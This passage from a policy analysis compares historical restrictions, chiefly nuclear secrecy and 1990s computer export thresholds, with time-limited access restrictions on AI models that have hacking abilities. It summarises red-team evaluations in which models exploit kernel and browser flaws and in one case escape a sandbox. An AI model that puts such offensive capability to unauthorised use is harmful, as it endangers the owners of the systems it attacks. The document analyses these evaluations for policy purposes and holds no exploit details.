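| Encryption key-length limits | Keep foreign messages readable | None for the limits; two years for the 56-bit exemption | About 8 years | Commercial pressure and foreign products, with some help from litigation |
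| H5N1 research pause, 2012 | Prevent accidents and misuse | 60 days | 369 days | Researchers' judgment after new safety guidance |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Mainly prevent accidents | Adoption of a new policy | 38 months | A review framework |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | Prevent accidents and foreign misuse | Agency rules and review bodies in place | Since May 2025 | Still in force in July 2026, alongside a funding ban with no end date |
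| Wartime patent secrecy | Keep inventions from the enemy | End of the war | About 5 years for most Second World War orders | Peace, though Congress kept the power |
| Peacetime patent secrecy | Protect national security | One year, renewable without limit | Since the early 1950s | Still in force; agencies rescind few orders |

In five of the seven rows, all or most of the restriction ended. But if each patent order counts as a separate case, the government ended only 40 of the 6,511 in force at some point in fiscal 2024, or 0.6 percent. Neither count gives the chance that an AI limit would end.

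The count also depends on which cases are included. GPS is famous partly because its restriction ended on a known date, through a clear decision. The table omits nuclear secrecy, which has lasted since the Second World War, and adding it would lower the share of restrictions that ended. Other restrictions may be unknown to the public because they are secret or because officials dropped them after a few weeks. The three influenza pauses also aren't independent cases, since each shaped the policy that followed.

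The number of restrictions that ended because of better defenses is even harder to determine, and ranges from zero to three depending on two judgments. GPS counts if the ability to deny the signal regionally was the decisive reason for lifting its restriction. The influenza pauses of 2012 and 2014 count if new rules are considered a defense against accidents.

A useful estimate of how often restrictions are lifted would require a complete list of similar restrictions, compiled without regard to whether they were lifted. The licenses for commercial imaging satellites would be a good place to start, because many companies received temporary restrictions under the same rules. NOAA would have to publish the restrictions it kept as well as those it removed.

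## Why did nuclear secrecy outlast the Manhattan Project?

Nuclear secrecy outlasted the Manhattan Project, the army program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, because the US Congress replaced the wartime controls with a permanent system. Under that system, nuclear information stays secret until an official decides to release it. The project had kept all its work secret, and in 1945 its leaders had to decide what to publish. The scientists who wrote the first release rules expected much of the secrecy to be temporary, and some of those rules resemble the expiry terms that people now propose for AI.

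### The first rules for release

On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives the three tests that a fact had to pass to appear in the Smyth Report:

1. It helped readers understand the project, or it helped scientists in their work.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it once they knew the project had succeeded.
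3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year.

The last test was how much work it would take to rediscover a secret. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, estimated that the Smyth Report would save a foreign government no more than three months. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told Congress that the big secret was that the bomb worked, which everyone had learned from the bombing of Hiroshima.

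In November 1945, Groves asked his scientific adviser Richard Tolman to draft a broader policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, which included Robert Oppenheimer, sorted the project's information into three classes. Class I was mostly basic science, which the committee wanted to release immediately. Class II had great peacetime value but could also help make bombs, and its release date would depend on "the probability and imminence of war." Class III was mostly military information, including the number of bombs, and would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really fallen.

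The committee thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. It therefore had a time limit in mind but set no date. Its conditions depended on the chance of war, which nobody could measure, rather than on defenses.

President Truman approved the policy, and the army issued its first guide in March 1946. At first the army wouldn't publish anything the guide didn't specifically list as unclassified. Scientists objected that the guide was supposed to leave the details to expert reviewers, and on July 22 the army agreed. Ten days later, the Atomic Energy Act made secrecy the default for the whole field.

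### Secret unless somebody decides otherwise

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Manhattan Project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data. The category covered "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium for them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data the commission had decided it could publish without harming national security.

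An ordinary government secret becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is "born classified," meaning it is secret from the moment it exists. If a physicist at a private company sketches a better bomb, the sketch is Restricted Data before any official knows about it. Under the 1946 act, sharing such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

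Releasing Restricted Data requires a decision. Under the 1946 standard, the Atomic Energy Commission had to find that publication would not "adversely" affect security. That was hard to conclude about any technical fact, since nearly all might help an adversary a little. In 1954 Congress changed the standard to no "undue risk." The current law, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, also requires the Energy Department, which has taken over the commission's role, to keep Restricted Data under "continuous review," but it sets no age at which a secret expires. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree to the release, and the president settles any disagreement.

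In 1995, President Clinton set an expiry date for other old secrets by ordering agencies to declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, with some exemptions. The order didn't apply to Restricted Data.

| | Ordinary secret under the 1995 order | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret | An official's decision | Its subject |
| What can end the secrecy | An official's decision, or age | An official's decision |
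| What happens after 25 years if nobody acts | It generally loses its classification | It stays secret |

The 1946 act also set a milestone by barring the United States from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses were in place. Meeting that condition depended on rival governments agreeing to inspect one another, which American officials couldn't bring about alone. In 1954 the government wanted to share reactor technology, so instead of waiting for the milestone, Congress dropped the need for a declaration and allowed exchanges under agreements with particular countries. The rest of the condition is still in the law 80 years after Congress first wrote it.

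### What the government released

Large parts of the field did become public. Quist reports the Energy Department's own estimates from the mid-1990s:

| Field | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separating uranium isotopes, including enrichment | About 50% | 1989 |
| Weapons technology | About 50% | 1993 |

Reactor technology became public because people wanted to use it. Through Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower promised to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy with other countries, and the 1954 act opened the field to private industry. Companies needed access to secret reports to build reactors. From April 1955 to February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports with possible commercial uses. They released 10,916 and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. A second review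 in 1957 released 9,076 of 18,677. Together, the reviews released about 40 percent of the reports.

By 1960, nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was public, although Quist points out that it was useful for weapons as well as power. The government accepted that risk because it wanted a nuclear industry.

Secrecy about controlled fusion ended even faster. In 1955 the government let the public know only that it was interested in fusion reactors and where it was studying them. The United States and Britain announced in August 1957 that they would open the research, and all information about the American program was public by 1959, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001). Nobody had a working fusion reactor, so publication probably gave away little of immediate military use.

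The next big release came after the Cold War ended. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an Openness Initiative with what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. About 50 experts then reviewed the department's classification rules, which filled some 50 headquarters guides and 800 local ones. Their review led the department to release many more topics, and its 1998 regulations listed 14 subject areas that officials should presume to be unclassified.

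The department wrote in its 2001 list that declassification decisions had become much less frequent since the review and would probably stay that way. It made 20 between April 2011 and March 2015, about five a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapon Declassification Decisions, 2011-2015* (2015).

The number of decisions is a poor measure of openness, because a decision can cover an entire field or a single fact. A 2018 decision revealed only that the government would move a metric ton of plutonium from one site to another. Releasing a fact also doesn't automatically release the documents that mention it, since they may contain other secrets.

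Even the Energy Department's list of declassification decisions became hard to get. The department marked the 2002 edition, the last in the series, for official use only, and the Federation of American Scientists had to obtain it through a freedom-of-information request, according to the federation's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009). The federation's *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions* (2021) reports that the department blacked out the subject of one decision in a later batch, apparently because it considered the subject too sensitive to disclose even after declassifying it.

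### Mistakes and reversals

In 1971, after someone leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Atomic Energy Commission began searching for documents that no longer needed to be secret. By the end of 1978, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and released about 1.5 million. To save time, the government required one review of each document instead of the usual two. At the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days. If they worked eight hours every day, each reviewed about one document a minute.

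In May 1978, a visitor without a security clearance found a report containing secret weapon designs in the open section of the Los Alamos library. Congress's auditors later reported that 6 percent of the documents released at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret, which would be about 14,000. Even though the Energy Department put the error rate for the whole declassification program at only 1 to 3 percent, it decided to protect every document released under the program as if it were still secret until someone had checked it again.

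A similar reversal followed Clinton's 1995 order. To meet its deadline, some agencies released whole series of files after checking only a sample. Some of the files contained Restricted Data that reviewers had missed, including pages clearly marked as such. Several senators complained of a "frenzied attempt" to meet the deadline.

Congress responded in October 1998 with an amendment to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999*. The amendment stopped automatic declassification until the government had a plan to protect nuclear secrets. Officials then had to check historical records for these secrets page by page, unless they had determined that the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any. A second amendment in 1999 extended the checks to records already released, and the two amendments became known as Kyl-Lott, after the senators behind them. The page-by-page rule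 was still in force in July 2026 under the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*.

The checks did find secrets. In 1999 the Department of Energy reviewed 948,000 pages that other agencies had released and found protected nuclear information on 14,890 of them, or one in 64. In another search, it found 489 sensitive documents in about 1.28 million pages. But when the department examined 2,591,400 pages of microfilm, it found nine sensitive pages. If each page took ten seconds, that search would have taken about 7,200 hours, or 800 hours for each sensitive page found.

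Page-by-page review therefore makes sense for only some collections. The exemption for records that are highly unlikely to contain secrets could prevent much of the wasted effort, but an official has to approve it and will take the blame if a secret turns up.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Morland did this by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb. Morland wrote an article about the design for *The Progressive*, a political magazine.

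The government sued, and in March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. The information was Restricted Data even though Morland had pieced it together himself. In May, the person who had found the misplaced report at Los Alamos found another there while looking for documents that might help the magazine. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information about the bomb, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

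The court order delayed Morland's article by several months but became useless once someone else published the idea. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the government could silence people who work out a nuclear secret for themselves, and the law stayed the same.

The Energy Department also doesn't declassify information just because it has leaked. The experts who reviewed its rules in the 1990s defended this policy, and it makes some sense. If several bomb designs are in circulation, an official who confirms one saves a foreign engineer from testing the others. But the policy also means that information can remain legally secret long after anyone can read it in a library.

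### Why has the secrecy lasted?

Nuclear secrecy lasted partly because nuclear weapons are still dangerous. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once defenders have patched it everywhere, but no defense against a nuclear explosion is comparably effective. A bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city, so a rule that released such designs after 25 years would make little sense.

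Imperfect secrecy can also be useful. The 1990s reviewers concluded that it could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it, and could make more advanced weapons much slower and more expensive to develop. A bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. Keeping designs secret adds to the delay already caused by the shortage of material.

Danger doesn't explain everything the government has kept secret, though. Knowing how many warheads the United States has doesn't help anyone build one. Aftergood (2019) reports in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* that the government refused to release the 2018 figure, although it had disclosed the number for every year through 2017. In October 2021 it published the figures through 2020, but it then withheld those for 2021 and 2022, according to the Federation of American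 Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*. It published those too in 2024. These reversals are unlikely to reflect changes in how dangerous the number is to know.

In a reply to reviewers of his history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein describes how the reasons for secrecy changed (*Roundtable Review 15-11*, Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023). At first, scientists wanted to keep German physicists from thinking about chain reactions. Later, officials wanted to hide the project from Congress, which might have shut it down, and then to surprise Japan. After the war, they cited the arms race with the Soviet Union, and later nuclear proliferation and terrorism.

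When one reason for nuclear secrecy expired, a new one could keep the system going. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly when it tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. If protecting that monopoly had been the only legal purpose of Restricted Data, Congress would have had to decide that year whether to continue the restrictions. But the 1946 act referred to "the common defense and security," which also covered any later threat.

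Wellerstein also emphasizes the institutions that grew up around secrecy. Clearances, guards and classification offices turned a wartime decision into routine work, which made secrecy more likely to continue. A minor example is the label "Restricted Use," which the Energy Department created in 1978 for information needed to build an enrichment plant in Ohio and abolished in 2000, 15 years after the government had canceled the plant.

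But institutions can't be the whole explanation either, because the Atomic Energy Commission released thousands of reactor reports within a year when industry and the White House wanted them. Wellerstein found that many officials inside the system shared its critics' concerns. Power companies had a lot to gain from reactor designs, but few people outside the system had as much to gain from, say, an old report on weapons metallurgy, so officials were under less pressure to release it.

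Officials were under a lot of pressure not to release secrets by mistake. Wrongly releasing one weapon design may cause a Senate inquiry, as happened in 1979, and the *Kyl-Lott Amendments* require the Energy Secretary to report any accidental release to two congressional committees and the president's national security adviser within 30 days. The law requires no similar report when officials withhold harmless documents, and an official who wrongly withholds a thousand chemistry reports will probably face no complaint.

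Some officials used secrecy to avoid blame. In 1947 and 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission withheld documents about radiation experiments on people because it feared lawsuits and embarrassment, even though releasing them would have harmed mainly the commission itself.

The fear of blame also makes release more expensive. An agency that worries about mistakes will have two people review each document, or have someone read every page. It has to pay for this work to release a document, but it can keep the document secret without any review.

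These explanations are hard to separate, but the 1995 order provides a rough comparison. Like nuclear secrets, military and diplomatic secrets cost money to review, and agencies had reason to fear blame for releasing them. Yet once the order set a deadline, agencies released large numbers of old records, some too hastily. Restricted Data had no such deadline. Fear, cost and habit mostly lead officials to do nothing, so whether a secret lasts depends largely on the default rule.

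That default has survived two expert challenges. In 1995, a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended that the burden of proof fall on whoever wanted to keep information secret. The Energy Department's own reviewers proposed that Congress end the "born classified" rule and let the Energy Secretary choose what to restrict. Congress did neither, and a year after the reviewers finished, it passed the first of the Kyl-Lott amendments.

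### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Wellerstein mentions AI as one of the fields where people now argue about secrecy. He doesn't think nuclear history offers simple answers, but he does draw the general lesson that systems of secrecy are "easier to create than to un-create." A law that restricted every model with certain hacking skills until an official approved its release would repeat the part of the Atomic Energy Act that did most to make nuclear secrecy permanent. With an expiry date, the restriction would instead end unless officials acted to extend it.

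Limits on AI distribution could easily repeat the one-sided reporting rule, but this would also be easy to avoid. An agency that had to report every misuse of a restricted model could also have to report how many hospitals and security teams it had turned away, and how many of those were later hacked. Officials would then have to answer for wrongly refusing access as well as for wrongly granting it.

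Lifting an AI limit would probably require less review than declassifying nuclear secrets, which are scattered through hundreds of millions of pages. The limit may cover only a few models, which a government could release with a single decision. The backlog would more likely consist of people applying for access, as Anthropic has already found with its Red Team tier.

The comparison fails most clearly because AI capabilities are easier to copy. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, while someone who downloads a model's weights has the complete capability and needs only computers, which they can rent. Independent rediscovery is also normal for AI models, whereas the *Progressive* case was unusual for nuclear secrets. Other developers keep making the same capability cheaper to reproduce, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months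 on hacking tasks. An AI limit with the legal default of Restricted Data could therefore stay in force for decades after it had stopped keeping the capability from anyone.

The Smyth Report's third test would handle this better. An AI version might allow the release of any capability that 15 competent engineers could reproduce within a year on a fixed budget. As computing and training methods got cheaper, more capabilities would pass the test without a change to the rule. But some might be released too early, because a lone criminal could not come close to funding 15 engineers for a year and would gain the capability only when somebody published it.

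Mistaken releases are also harder to reverse for AI models than for documents. The Energy Department could put 1.4 million documents back under protection, and few people had read most of them. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An error rate of 1 to 3 percent might be tolerable for old reports or for online access that a developer can switch off, but it would be alarming for open-weight models that could help someone start a pandemic.

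Biology is also where the nuclear case for long-lasting secrecy applies best, because defenses against a new pathogen may take years to develop or never be good enough. Even there, the nuclear history suggests restricting a few details rather than a whole field. The 1995 committee recommended strict security around "sharply defined and narrowly circumscribed areas" and little or none around less sensitive ones. By then the government had published all its basic nuclear science but was still protecting about half of its weapons technology.

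## Does each new generation of models reopen the window?

An expiry date would keep a limit on an AI model from lasting by default, the way nuclear secrecy has lasted. But the treadmill problem is that even if every limit ends on time, a limit on the next model may already have begun.

Suppose a government restricts each new model for L months, and developers produce a new one every g months. If L is at least g, some model is always restricted. In the invented example below, each limit lasts 12 months and a new model arrives every four months.

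| Month | New model | Best model open to the public | Restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | None | A |
| 4 | B | None | A, B |
| 8 | C | None | A, B, C |
| 12 | D | A | B, C, D |
| 16 | E | B | C, D, E |
| 20 | F | C | D, E, F |

From month 12 on, three models (L divided by g) are restricted at any time, so the public's best model is three generations behind the newest. With a three-month limit, the public would have the newest model for one month in every four.

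Supporters of the 12-month limit could truthfully say that every limit had ended on schedule, even though critics would be right that the public had never had the best model. A hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software may need only what model A can do, so it waits a year and then has the tool for good. But a small security firm that competes with approved companies needs the same models they have, so it stays three models behind for as long as the scheme lasts.

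A new model reopens the window only if it endangers something that earlier models didn't, so g should measure the time between such models. If every fourth model does so, g is 16 months, and a 12-month limit leaves four months in every 16 unrestricted. A law that restricts a described capability, as the specimen clause does, would produce fewer overlapping limits than a law that restricts every new model.

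Tying limits to defensive milestones can make the delay grow with each new model. Suppose a new model arrives every four months, and hospitals need six months to protect themselves against each one and can't start on the next until they have finished with the last. If model A arrives in month 0, they finish with A in month 6, B in month 12 and C in month 18. B arrived in month 4 and C in month 8, so the limits last six, eight and ten months. Every model still reaches the public eventually, but each wait is two months longer than the one before.

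### OpenAI's cyber models in 2026

OpenAI offers its cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a trusted access program. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking, to use in authorized research and security tests.

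Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, counts four such models released in April, June, August and November 2026. The longest gap, from August to November, was just under three months, so a three-month limit on each model would have kept at least one restricted at all times.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber to vetted defenders on August 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It opened the model to every Daybreak Red customer 87 days later, on November 5. That same day, it released GPT-6 Cyber to only a select group of those customers, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). In the model above, L equaled g, so there was no day between the two launches when all Red customers had OpenAI's newest cyber model.

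Some Red customers may lack the newest cyber model only temporarily, because OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber would reach all of them within weeks. If that takes six weeks and the next cyber model arrives ten weeks after GPT-6 Cyber's release, every Red customer will have the newest model for four weeks.

The public is worse off than the treadmill model predicts. In that model, everyone gets each capability eventually, but OpenAI isn't making GPT-5.6 Cyber broadly available, and Anthropic's access tiers have no end date either. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 percent of requests for advanced hacking work, such as chaining exploits together. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its ordinary safeguards and 2 percent through Daybreak Blue, so approval for the lower tier made almost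 no difference for this kind of work.

The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, is also more capable. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, it scored 48.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, scored 42.4 percent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. By the time all Red customers could use GPT-5.6 Cyber, two newer OpenAI models had outscored it.

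These are OpenAI's own figures, and scores from different announcements may not be comparable. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 39.5 percent on ExploitGym. That is higher than its successor's 32.1 percent, yet OpenAI said in August that the successor did better. The company has probably changed the test or how it runs it.

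OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, gives some evidence that a window has reopened, though a higher score alone doesn't show this. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with an identical research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. The gain over GPT-5.6 Cyber may be smaller. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown and 360 were already known. The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought. A maintainer who had put off fixing a flaw because it seemed impossible to exploit would have to reconsider.

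### How fast is hacking ability growing?

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take human experts, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is more sensitive to AISI's choice of tasks and to the times humans need to complete them, which were partly experts' guesses. AISI also limits each model to a small amount of computing so that old and new results are comparable, so the results understate what the models can do.

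Under a 12-month limit, faster progress widens the gap between public and restricted models. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a model that has just become public handles tasks about a third as long as the newest restricted model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the fraction is about a sixth. The wider gap also gives approved defenders a bigger lead.

Forecasts have underestimated how quickly models improve, which makes them unreliable for planning. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. After two OpenAI models solved it, AISI wrote that it had no evidence the acceleration would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An official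 who set L in January assuming that new dangers arrive once a year could have faced several overlapping limits by December.

### The computer export thresholds of the 1990s

The US government had a similar problem with powerful computers. It worried that foreign militaries would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes, so it required a license to export any machine above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers improved so quickly that any fixed threshold soon covered ordinary office equipment.

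The government therefore kept raising the threshold. In 1994 it increased the speed that defined a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. A new system announced in 1995 sorted countries into tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed one for anything above 7,000 MTOPS. That threshold rose to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. From 1995 on it doubled about every 16 months.

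A computer that needed an export license one year could usually be sold freely a few years later, but Chinese companies could never buy the fastest American machines without one. The license thresholds also lagged behind the speed of ordinary computers. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon.

Officials raised the thresholds because the government couldn't control machines that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere, and because American companies wanted to sell them, not because anyone had built a defense against nuclear weapons or codebreaking. The limit had become a way to preserve a lead, since American laboratories had designed most of the country's nuclear weapons on slower computers than the ones that still needed a license.

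An AI limit could work the same way. Suppose a government restricted any model that could handle hacking tasks more than a quarter as long as those the leading model could handle. A leading model would leave the restricted group once the task length at the frontier had doubled twice, which takes 16 months at AISI's slower rate and a little over nine at the faster one. Nobody would have to revise the rule as models improved. But it would always cover the best model, so a government that adopted it should say openly that it wanted a permanent restriction on the frontier.

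Slow procedures for changing limits would cause more trouble for AI than they did for computers. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice before selling certain computers to countries such as China, and made the president wait six months for any increase in the notice threshold to take effect. It shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000. If the longest hacking task a model can handle doubles in length every 4.7 months, it becomes 2.4 times as long during a six-month wait.

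### Can defenders stay ahead of attackers?

Supporters of temporary limits can accept that the public never has the newest model and still think the scheme works. In month 16 of the example, approved defenders have model E, while attackers who depend on public releases have model B. If the defenders fix everything E can find before attackers get an equivalent, E's release does little harm. The same can happen with F and G, so that each window closes on time even though the limits continue.

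This requires defenders to finish with every generation before attackers catch up, which may happen in far less than 12 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to eight months on hacking tasks, so a 12-month limit may give defenders a lead of only four to eight months. After that, it mainly holds back defenders who haven't been able to get approval. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers already say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

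Even approved defenders still have to fix the flaws that a better model finds. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each working exploit, so a large company can afford to search a major product for flaws. But according to Clubic, by the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux flaws to the maintainers with proposed patches and was still working on fixes for the others. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that owners had patched everything OpenAI found, which is hard to reconcile with Clubic's account. Any flaws still unfixed when the next model arrives add to the backlog, as in the hospital example.

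OpenAI says it now uses a significant amount of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free. If other AI developers did the same with each new model before selling it, the volunteers who maintain that software would have less to do, though they would still need to review the patches and their users would need to install them.

### Will the flaws run out?

If a program has a finite number of flaws and defenders keep fixing them, each new model should eventually find fewer. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April 2026, and in November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more. The two counts measure different things, so the 70 percent drop over seven months doesn't by itself show that Firefox has fewer flaws left to find.

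| | April | November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 271 | 81 |
| Model | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Who searched | Mozilla, with Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Severity | All levels | High only |
| Earlier AI searches | Opus 4.6 | Several generations of models |

The website corsummit reports that 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. If that is right, the fair comparison is between 180 and 81, a drop of 55 percent. Even this smaller drop could come from a less thorough search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the spring results partly to the model and partly to the company's much better techniques for directing models and filtering out false reports. OpenAI's researchers used a different method, and nobody has published how much computing each search took.

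The counts also leave out the flaws defenders found in between. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says GPT-6 Cyber found flaws after "further hardening with multiple generations of frontier models." Without knowing how many flaws those models found, nobody can tell whether the number left to find was shrinking.

The two searches of Firefox, which found 271 flaws and then 81 more, don't show how many remain. If Firefox had 400 flaws to begin with, 48 are left and defenders have nearly finished, but if it had 5,000, 4,648 are left and they have hardly begun. Researchers can't estimate the total from the overlap between the two searches, because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws found in the first and OpenAI counted only new ones in the second.

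Counting published security notices would be no better. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found internally into one notice and now publishes one for each. This change would raise the number of notices even if Mozilla found no more flaws than before. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, in part because companies don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves.

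The November result counts against one optimistic claim. After the Mythos search, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, told Wired that automated tools could now cover, as far as Mozilla could tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs" (quoted in Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*). Either the tools hadn't covered everything, or programmers had added dozens of serious flaws since. The second explanation is plausible because Firefox has released new versions faster since September.

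Mozilla could find out whether new models reopen the window by checking when each of the 81 flaws entered the code. Flaws in code that Mythos had already searched would show that a stronger model or a better method still finds what earlier ones missed, so the window does reopen. Flaws in new code would show that programmers need to use the models before each release. To measure whether flaws are running out, someone would also have to repeat the same search at regular intervals, with the same model and budget, and count flaws of the same severity each time.

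### Does hardening carry over?

A patch removes one flaw, but some protections work even against flaws that nobody has found. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process, so an attacker who exploits one flaw needs a second to reach the rest of the computer. If protections like this also hold against stronger models, defenders don't have to start again with each generation.

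The security lab Irregular has tested this with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real phones, databases and networks with their usual defenses in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Before each run, it predicts how hard the target will be based on factors such as how many people have already searched the target for flaws and how many steps an attack would take (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026).

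Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the browser's second layer of defense. In an ordinary installation, Astra would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

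Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels are imperfect predictions, and the Elite challenges may have been hard for reasons other than good defenses. Irregular also did the evaluation with OpenAI. Still, the results are evidence that strong protections held while the number of solved challenges more than doubled. Riley reports that Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra but better on long tasks, and that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set.

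OpenAI's experts got further when they tested Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control. Part of the difference may be that human experts led those tests. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened," since neither company's account defines exactly which protections a target must have to qualify.

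Zero Energy is a clearer case of protections that failed after one generation, since they stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not the Astra models. The median cost was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and about 60 percent lower with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a window can also widen because an attack gets cheaper. But the network had gaps that a careful company might have closed. Help Net Security reports that, among other things, it lacked patches released from September 2026 onward.

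Rebuilding software to resist unknown flaws takes much longer than patching. Mozilla has adopted Rust, a programming language that prevents some common memory errors, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code. But if the rebuilt software also resists attacks that use newer models, defenders have to do most of this work only once.

Defenders could catch up with new releases if their work on one model shortened the work on later ones. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to rebuild their systems after model A, then three months to deal with each later model. If a new model comes out every four months, a milestone limit lasts 12 months for A, 11 for B and 10 for C. By month 36 the hospitals have caught up. Each limit then lasts three months, so the public has the newest model for one month in every four. A model that defeated the rebuilt protections would require another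 12-month rebuild.

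## Who gains while access is limited, and do the gains last?

Approved users of a restricted model can fix their own systems before attackers catch up. They can also use the model to get ahead of competitors who lack approval. The lock-in objection is that approved users keep this lead over competitors even after an expiry clause ends the restriction.

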